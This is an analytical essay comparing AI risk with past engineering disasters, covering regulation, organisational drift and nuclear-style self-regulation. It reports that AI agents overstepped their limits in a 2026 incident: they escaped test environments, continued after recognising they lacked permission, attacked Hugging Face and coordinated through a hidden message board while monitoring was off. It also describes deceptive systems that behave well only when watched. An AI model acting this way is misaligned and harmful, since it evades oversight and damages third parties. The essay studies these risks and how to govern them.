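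A mistake can disable the very mechanism engineers built in for making corrections, as happened with the Viking 1 lander. NASA designed the lander to accept software updates by radio. In 1982 an update meant to protect the battery accidentally overwrote the software that pointed the antenna. The lander could no longer receive updates, including one that would have undone the damage.

Yudkowsky uses the disaster analogy to argue that AI is more dangerous than nuclear technology or spaceflight. He writes that even Chernobyl's reactor design "almost worked", and that its engineers had a written theory of why it should not explode, while AI companies have no such theory for their models. He takes the old disasters as evidence that competent people often fail at new and difficult tasks. The recoveries that followed don't reassure him about AI, because he thinks a failure there would be final.

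The probe failures support only part of this argument. They show that tests can miss important conditions and that a single fault can disable the means of repair. They cannot show that a misaligned AI would be able to kill everyone, which the argument also requires. Bales notes that sceptics doubt AI will be so eager for power, or so capable of seizing it, though he thinks a society already weakened by other harms would be easier to take over. NASA was also able to launch more probes, and its later Mars missions benefited from the earlier losses. A reader who doubts that an AI failure would be final can therefore take the same examples as evidence that an industry can learn from its failures.

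### What smaller accidents can teach

Many of Yudkowsky's critics accept that there will be a first critical try but expect to learn a great deal before it. A commenter on the 2026 essay attributes this view to Paul Christiano, Joe Carlsmith and other AI safety researchers. On this view, researchers can study the types of misalignment that appear early while systems are still safe, and can use well-behaved AIs to do much of the safety work before other types appear. The commenter thinks the dispute is about how much of what people learn from weaker systems will apply to stronger ones, and that Yudkowsky's examples cannot settle it. This criticism is fair, because Mars Observer shows that lessons can fail to carry over but not how often they do.

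*OpenAI's Rogue Agents Are a Normal Accident* (Foundation for American Innovation, 2026) makes the historical case for learning from small accidents by comparing the Hugging Face incident with the Morris worm. On 2 November 1988 Robert Tappan Morris, a graduate student at Cornell, released a program that copied itself from computer to computer. He wanted to measure the size of the network, but a bug made the program spread out of control. Within hours it reached about 6,000 machines, roughly a tenth of the internet. Administrators who mostly did not know one another worked out a defence overnight. A permanent Computer Emergency Response Team (CERT) at Carnegie Mellon University was announced five weeks later.

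The Foundation considers such accidents useful when they do little damage and people can understand them, because they expose weaknesses before a deliberate attacker does. It argues that society may reasonably decide to live with the accidents and learn from them. This reverses Perrow's conclusion, as the Foundation partly acknowledges, because Perrow called accidents normal to argue that society should redesign or abandon some technologies. The Foundation's approach makes sense only if society survives the accidents, and Yudkowsky denies that it would.

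The Foundation's history is also evidence against quick learning. CERT began with four part-time workers, some with no background in security. Building a wider network of response teams took more than 15 years, mainly because its members had to learn to trust one another. When the Melissa virus struck in 1999, much of the world still had no team. The Foundation concludes that there will not be two decades to do the same work for AI.

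OpenAI had smaller accidents to learn from before the Hugging Face break-in in July. According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), the company's technical report shows that it missed, and failed to act on, several signs that its models were breaking out of their test environments. OpenAI learned faster after the break-in. Its *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models* explains that the company first regarded the break-in mainly as a security problem, and later concluded that its models had resorted to misaligned strategies to solve hard tasks. The nuclear safety group took six years to make a comparable change to its account of Chernobyl.

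How much a small failure reveals also depends on whether the system can judge when resisting correction would succeed. The Morris worm would have behaved the same way whether or not anyone was watching. A more capable AI might cooperate with correction only while it expected resistance to fail. Suppose we think a system has a 10 per cent chance of being deceptive in this way and a 90 per cent chance of being sound. If a deceptive system would never fail a test, a thousand passed tests leave the probability of deception at 10 per cent, because a sound system would pass them all too. If a deceptive system would fail one test in a thousand on average, a thousand passed tests reduce the probability to about 4 per cent.

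Investigators can therefore learn a lot about such a system from bad behaviour but little from good behaviour. The agents that attacked Hugging Face showed a tendency to continue after recognising that they lacked permission, and they left written reasoning that investigators could read. A system able to prevent correction might leave no such record. Further training to fix the visible failure might remove the tendency or teach the system to hide it, and the next round of tests could give the same results either way.

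Developers can try to bring out dangerous behaviour early, for instance by giving a system what looks like a chance to misbehave without consequences. *AGI Ruin* concedes that this would help if researchers predict which problems will arise later, produce them in the laboratory, and find solutions that still work on the stronger system. Small accidents can reveal problems that researchers had not thought to look for.

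### What governments did after July 2026

The Hugging Face incident was an early test of the claim about public reaction. OpenAI called the incident a "warning shot", and the first political response, the AI Kill Switch Act, was introduced the day after the company's disclosure. The bill's sponsor, the California Democrat Ted Lieu, said the country needed it to prevent "catastrophic harm". The bill would let the Department of Homeland Security order a company to shut down a model in certain emergencies, according to Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026).

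Congress had not passed the bill by the end of September, and it will lapse unless both chambers pass it before the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027. The Senate's own proposals were no further along. *Sen.John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday* (Stanciuc, 2026) lists three as of mid-September: Kennedy's kill switch bill, a ban on superintelligence from Bernie Sanders and a safety bill from Josh Hawley. None had a timetable for a vote.

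Senator John Kennedy, a Louisiana Republican, tried to pass his AI Emergency Button Act on 16 September by unanimous consent, a shortcut that a single objection defeats. Touchberry's *John Kennedy's AI ‘kill switch’ bill killed by Rand Paul* (2026) reports that Paul, a fellow Republican, objected. The episode therefore reveals little about how many senators supported the bill, although the headline of Anadolu Agency's *US Senate blocks AI ‘kill switch’ bill amid debate over superintelligence risks* (2026) could suggest that a majority voted it down.

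The stalled negotiations are better evidence of how the Senate responded. On the day of Paul's objection, Everett and Gold reported in *Congress’ AI safety window is closing* (2026) that the chance to act before the November elections had almost gone. Their *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (2026) reported that talks between the parties had stalled by 29 September, and that it was unclear whether senators could even introduce a joint bill before the elections.

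Australia's parliament questioned OpenAI about the breach of its health portal, and Prime Minister Albanese complained that the company had taken too long to reveal it. OpenAI itself imposed the most immediate restrictions, which it can reverse whenever it likes. ABC News reports that the company paused training of its most advanced models and delayed the release of GPT-6.1 Astra over safety concerns.

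This record counts against a broad version of the public reaction claim, in which any alarming AI incident leads promptly to regulation, but it is a poor test of Hinton's version. He expects a blackout that ordinary people would feel, whereas the 2026 break-ins killed nobody, and the public learned of them from company statements. Laws also take time. Congress took until June 1980, 15 months after Three Mile Island, to require new emergency plans for nuclear plants, and the Senate talks stalled only about ten weeks after OpenAI's disclosure.

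The number of incidents could matter as much as their severity. Bales concedes that a dramatic accident might lead to careful regulation, which would reduce other harms from AI too. He also warns of disaster fatigue, in which repeated disasters make a society less resilient. Three Mile Island was a single accident that dominated the news for days. The AI incidents of 2026 reached the public as a series of disclosures over several months, most of them about damage that few people could see.

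## Whether the organisational lessons hold without a mature engineering theory

Harm that few people can see is hard to regulate without a measure of safety, and nuclear regulators have one. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) uses a benchmark of no more than one core-damage accident in 10,000 years of running a reactor. Designers can calculate how quickly a core heats up when it loses coolant, and NASA's engineers could measure how deeply hot gas had burned into an O-ring.

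AI developers can do nothing comparable, which is the basis of the missing-theory objection. Nobody can work out from a model's weights whether it is safe, or say which measurable properties would make it safe. The objection threatens the organisational claim in particular, because normalization of deviance is a drift away from a norm and so cannot happen in AI development if the field has no agreed norms.

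### How engineers calculate the risk of a meltdown

*The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) describes how probabilistic risk assessment works at a nuclear plant. Analysts start with an event such as a leaking pipe and draw an event tree, which branches on whether each safety system works. For each safety system they also draw a fault tree, working back from its failure to the broken parts and human errors that could cause it. Analysts estimate the probabilities from operating records, component tests and expert judgement.

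For example, suppose a serious leak happens once in 100 years. The emergency cooling fails if both of its pumps fail, each with a chance of 1 in 20, or if a shared valve sticks, with a chance of 1 in 400. If the pumps fail independently, both fail 1 time in 400, so the cooling fails about 1 time in 200. If the operators then fail to prevent core damage 1 time in 10, this sequence damages the core once in 200,000 years. Twenty such sequences would together reach the NRC's benchmark. A real assessment covers thousands of sequences and also estimates how much radioactive material would escape and whom it would harm.

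Regulators also require a simpler kind of proof. The designer must assume a major pipe break and the worst single failure of a safety system, then show from the physics that the fuel stays below a fixed temperature. The design passes or fails on that result, however unlikely the break is.

Analysts would struggle with almost every step of this for a frontier model, meaning one of the most capable general-purpose models. People use such a model for so many purposes that analysts could not be confident they had listed every way it might cause harm. They would have few operating records, and those would come from older models. They also could not use a blueprint to fill the gaps, because training produces a model's internal structure without anyone designing it. Touzet and colleagues quote the International AI Safety Report, in which scientists say current knowledge of these models is more like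 knowledge of "growing brains or biological cells" than knowledge of power plants.

Companies mostly publish scores for what their models can do instead. Touzet and colleagues treat such scores as an input to a risk assessment, since a score alone doesn't show how often harm would occur or how bad it would be. To link scores to risk, researchers in one study they review showed cybersecurity experts tasks that a language model can solve, then asked how likely an attacker with that model would be to complete a given step of an attack. The resulting probabilities are very uncertain. If an accident takes three steps, and the experts' estimates for each differ by a factor of 10, the highest overall estimate is 1,000 times the lowest. A regulator could hardly use such estimates to enforce a limit like the NRC's.

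AI companies also make less use of their own incidents than nuclear analysts do. According to a November 2025 update to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025), even leading companies with formal safety frameworks often have no system for linking incidents to their safety documents.

### Feynman and the shuttle estimates

NASA had the physics and the measurements, but its staff still disagreed widely about the risk. Richard Feynman, a physicist on the Rogers Commission, wrote in an appendix to its report that estimates of the chance of losing a shuttle ranged from about 1 in 100 to 1 in 100,000. The higher figures came from working engineers and the lower ones from managers. Feynman pointed out that at 1 in 100,000, NASA could have launched a shuttle every day for 300 years and expected to lose only one.

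The shuttle programme lost 2 of its 135 flights. The chance of losing at least two was about 39 per cent if the engineers' estimate of 1 in 100 per flight was right, and roughly one in a million if the managers' estimate was.

Measuring the O-rings had not settled the matter either. In one case, gas had burned a third of the way through a ring's radius. Since the ring would fail only at three times that depth, NASA claimed a safety factor of three. Feynman rejected this reasoning because the designers had not meant the rings to erode at all, so any erosion was a sign that something was wrong and that nobody fully understood it.

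Mature engineering made NASA's misjudgement easier to expose, though it did not prevent it. Feynman could cite a clear standard, that the shuttle's O-rings should not erode, and the failure record of earlier rockets. Someone who thinks an AI company is too confident has much less evidence of this kind to cite.

The nuclear industry also lacked most of the tools in 1979 that this objection assumes it had. The first large probabilistic study of reactor accidents had appeared only four years before the Three Mile Island accident, and Touzet and colleagues write that the method spread after the accident. The NRC adopted safety goals in 1986. Comparing AI with today's nuclear industry therefore means comparing it with an industry that has already changed in response to its own accidents.

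AI companies have some norms, including ones they wrote themselves. OpenAI's preparedness framework defines a "critical" level of cybersecurity risk that calls for the strictest safeguards. After the Hugging Face incident, Fortune (2026) asked the founder of the Midas Project, an AI watchdog group, whether the models had reached that level. "I think a plain reading of it would say yes," he said. OpenAI did not answer the question directly. Because OpenAI both wrote the rule and decides what it means, it can drift from the rule more easily.

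Other norms need no theory of the model. Staff can check whether a test environment that should have no internet access has a route to the internet, and whether monitoring software is running. An organisation can drift away from norms like these just as NASA did, so a good part of the organisational claim holds despite the missing-theory objection.

### The four mechanisms

Defenders of the analogy can also argue that it was always about organisations, whatever machines they run. Barkett and colleagues base their case on four mechanisms, and each has to hold separately in AI companies.

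Production pressure is the push to deliver, which turns safety work into a source of delay. When Airbus announced a new version of its A320, Boeing responded by modifying the old 737, which was quicker than designing a new aircraft and spared airlines the cost of simulator training for their pilots. But the larger engines changed how the plane handled, and Boeing compensated with the software that later caused the two crashes. Kroll and colleagues describe similar pressure at Chernobyl, where the plant delayed its test until late at night so that nearby factories could meet their end-of-quarter quotas. The shift that was left to run the test did not recognise the danger. AI companies race one another to release models, and the rivalry between the US and Chinese governments adds to the pressure. Production pressure is the easiest mechanism to find in AI, but it is weak evidence by itself because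 almost every company has deadlines.

False assurance from prior success is the belief that a system is safe because nothing has gone wrong yet. Challenger was lost on the shuttle programme's 25th flight. The 24 safe flights before it did not rule out a high risk. Even if the chance of disaster had been 1 in 9 on each flight, NASA would have had about a 6 per cent chance of completing all 24 safely. At the loss rate the programme eventually recorded, the chance was 70 per cent. Kroll and colleagues report that Boeing told regulators its software had already worked well in a military tanker, although the version in the 737 MAX differed in important ways. AI companies rely on good test results and uneventful releases of earlier models. This is a weaker argument than NASA's, because a new model can differ from the last one far more than one shuttle flight differed from another.

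Structural secrecy is Vaughan's term for how the division of labour and reporting lines keep information from the people who need it, without anyone trying to hide it. In 1977, 18 months before the Three Mile Island accident, a relief valve stuck open at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio and the operators misread the situation. An engineer at the company that supplied both reactors urged it to send operators clear instructions, but the instructions had not reached Three Mile Island when the same kind of valve stuck open there and the operators made much the same mistake.

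OpenAI's August report contains a close parallel. Around 26 May 2026, an internal team saw an agent using the improvised message board through which agents later coordinated their attack. On 27 June, staff responding to another security incident traced it to the same board. Apparently neither discovery reached the safety and security leaders who could have acted on it. This is the best match of the four because it depends on a record of who knew what and when.

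Independent oversight erodes when a regulator comes to trust a company instead of checking its work. Boeing first intended its software to act only in rare, steep climbs. During development, it gave the software more power over the aircraft and let it depend on a single sensor, judging each change acceptable. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) might have caught this, but it had authorised Boeing employees to do much of the safety analysis. Congressional investigators found that FAA managers had also overruled their own engineers who raised concerns.

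AI companies similarly write their own safety policies, run the tests and decide whether they have passed. But the FAA had decades of independent expertise that could erode, while most governments have never had any for frontier AI, so "erosion" is the wrong word here. Barkett and colleagues partly concede this by calling AI governance "embryonic by historical standards". The danger may be just as great, but governments would have to build oversight from scratch, and the people who know most about the systems already work for the companies.

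### The warnings at OpenAI

The most direct evidence of production pressure came out in September 2026. *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn’t doing enough about security* (2026), The Straits Times' reprint of a *New York Times* article, reports that two OpenAI employees emailed top executives months before the Hugging Face attack. They worried that the company was not properly monitoring its newest models during tests. Executives replied that the tests had to go ahead as quickly as possible so that the models could be released on time. The employees said that OpenAI took no extra precautions.

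Independent researchers told the newspaper that OpenAI had also dismissed them at first when they reported flaws that exposed staff messages, internal code and users' conversations with ChatGPT. OpenAI said that it was committed to safety and that it acted promptly on reported problems.

Reporters who look for ignored warnings after an accident will usually find some. Nobody outside OpenAI knows how many similar emails came before tests that went well, so the existence of a warning is weak evidence of how reckless the company was. But the employees complained specifically about monitoring during tests, and OpenAI later acknowledged that its monitoring software had not been running on the tests from which the agents escaped.

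It is less clear that the emails show normalization of deviance, because they don't reveal what OpenAI's executives believed. Marcus (2026), in *OpenAI was warned, months before the Hugging Face incident*, sees a "greedy company" making a bad choice. He compares the case with the Ford Pinto, a 1970s car whose maker was accused of weighing the price of a safer fuel tank against the cost of deaths. Vaughan had expected to find a similar choice at NASA, but concluded that its managers sincerely believed the launch was safe.

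The difference affects what to do next. Marcus wants OpenAI to replace its management, and the board to be liable if it does not. But if the executives had grown used to the risk, their replacements might well do the same. Barkett and colleagues therefore want safety staff with the power to stop a release, and a duty to answer objections in writing. Kroll and colleagues warn that letting people raise concerns achieves little unless the organisation has agreed beforehand which concerns will be decisive.

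### Drift or learning

Barkett and colleagues acknowledge several weaknesses in their argument. The full evidence for normalization exists only after a disaster, so they cannot show that it is under way at AI companies now. An engineer can inspect a worn O-ring, but it is often unclear whether a model's odd behaviour is a warning sign or normal. AI companies are also far more aware of the dangers than NASA or Boeing was, and employ large safety teams. Barkett and colleagues reply that awareness does not help much while the organisation stays the same, but they admit that this is hard to verify.

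It does propose a test based on how AI companies revise their published safety policies. If a company is learning, its revisions should follow new information about safety, and its limits should become stricter or more precise. If it is drifting, the revisions should follow competitive events, such as a rival's release, and the language should become more permissive.

This is a good idea, but the results would be hard to interpret. A rival's release can be both a competitive threat and new information about what models can do. A company may relax a rule because it discovered that the rule did not help. There are also few companies and few revisions to study. OpenAI published its framework in December 2023 and a second version in April 2025. The second version allowed the company to adjust its requirements if a competitor released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, which is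 the sort of clause we would expect from drift. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that rates AI companies, has warned that many of them are quietly walking back safety commitments, according to KQED. A policy may also stay the same while staff stop following it. At NASA, the burden of proof reversed even though managers followed the procedure faithfully, and comparing editions of the rules would not have revealed the change.

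The companies' behaviour after July 2026 supports the learning interpretation. OpenAI promised to isolate its test environments, restrict their internet access and use more computing power for monitoring, according to ITPro's *Six things OpenAI learned about AI from the Hugging Face incident*. It also paused training of its most advanced models, and Kahn (2026) notes that Anthropic paused some of its training for a time. These steps slowed the companies during a race, which is hard to explain if production pressure decides everything.

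But NASA also learned after the Challenger accident. It grounded the shuttle for 32 months, redesigned the joint and reorganised its safety staff, then lost Columbia a little over 14 years after flights resumed. Both interpretations therefore predict a strong reaction in the first few months, but they differ on whether the precautions will last through a long run of uneventful tests.

Outside evaluators could help to answer that. According to Fortune (2026), OpenAI asked two research groups, METR and Redwood Research, in August to examine only the week from 7 to 13 July, which excluded the earlier discoveries of the message board. The terms improved in the autumn. In October, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that six METR staff would have access similar to its employees'. Anthropic cannot veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. In November, OpenAI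 described agreements with METR and three other groups in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. The groups can publish independently within an agreed scope, though OpenAI may remove confidential information and ask for delays.

These changes look like learning by the test Barkett and colleagues propose, because they followed safety failures and made the companies easier to check. Evaluators who work inside the company are also well placed to notice a warning that never reached the right manager. But they are there because the companies agreed to it, and they cannot stop a release. The paper calls for evaluators who do not need a developer's cooperation, and neither arrangement provides them.

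### Copying the nuclear industry's self-regulation

Akhil Bhardwaj argues in *AI giants are one big mistake away from catastrophe* that AI companies are "hostages of one another" because one reckless company can push the rest to follow and one disaster could discredit them all. He proposed in October 2026 that they copy how the nuclear industry regulated itself after Three Mile Island.

The utilities founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) in 1979 because they believed that another accident anywhere could ruin them all. *A critical moment for the nuclear safety policeman* (Camacho, 2026) explains that INPO monitors data from its members' plants, sends inspectors and spreads the best practices they find. Membership is voluntary, but every American utility with a nuclear plant belongs. The NRC's chair, Ho Nieh, calls INPO's inspections "way more intrusive than anything the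 NRC does". A 1998 study at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology linked INPO's work to fewer unexpected shutdowns, which are expensive, so the utilities also had a commercial reason to cooperate.

They also had a legal reason. As the newsletter writer Aashish Reddy explains, the Price-Anderson Act makes every operator contribute if the damage from a major accident exceeds one plant's insurance, so each utility stands to lose money through another's carelessness. AI companies share a reputation, but they don't have to pay for one another's accidents. They also compete for the same customers, whereas most utilities in 1979 had a regional monopoly and could show engineers from other utilities how they worked without losing business.

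INPO also had a regulator behind it. It criticised the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania for years with little effect. In 1987 the NRC shut the plant down after learning that operators were sleeping on duty, and only after that did INPO's criticism help to force out the utility's top managers. AI companies have no such regulator. Several of them made an accord at the White House on 29 September 2026 that commits them to independent audits and supervision by their boards. President Trump called it "morally binding", but Steinbock (2026) objects in *Why the Trump Cabinet Opted for Existential AI Risks* that it has no effective means of enforcement.

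The missing theory is also a problem for peer inspection. INPO's inspectors could compare plants because most plants used similar large reactors. The institute is now having trouble recruiting companies that plan smaller and newer designs. Only one of the nine companies in a federal programme for advanced reactors had joined INPO's scheme for suppliers by April 2026. An adviser to one of the others said it was too early to commit before the NRC had decided how to oversee such reactors. If nuclear companies hesitate to accept peer inspection when their designs differ and the rules are unsettled, AI companies are likely to hesitate more.

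Still, inspectors do not need a theory of AI models to examine how a company works. The Armstrong Institute's *A powerful idea from the nuclear industry* recommends INPO's approach to hospitals, which also have no equivalent of a core-damage calculation. Inspectors from other AI companies could check whether monitoring runs during every test, whether a sealed environment is actually sealed, and how long a warning takes to reach someone who can stop the work. OpenAI would have failed all three checks in the summer of 2026.

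Agreeing on such a list would create a shared standard, which might acquire some legal force. *Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, 2025) points out that American courts judge negligence by what is reasonable as well as by what is customary. In a 1932 case, a court faulted a tugboat's owner for not carrying a working radio receiver, although most tugboats had none. A company that ignored a published list could face the same argument after an accident. But a company could pass every item on the list and still release a dangerous model, because no inspector yet knows how to check the model itself.
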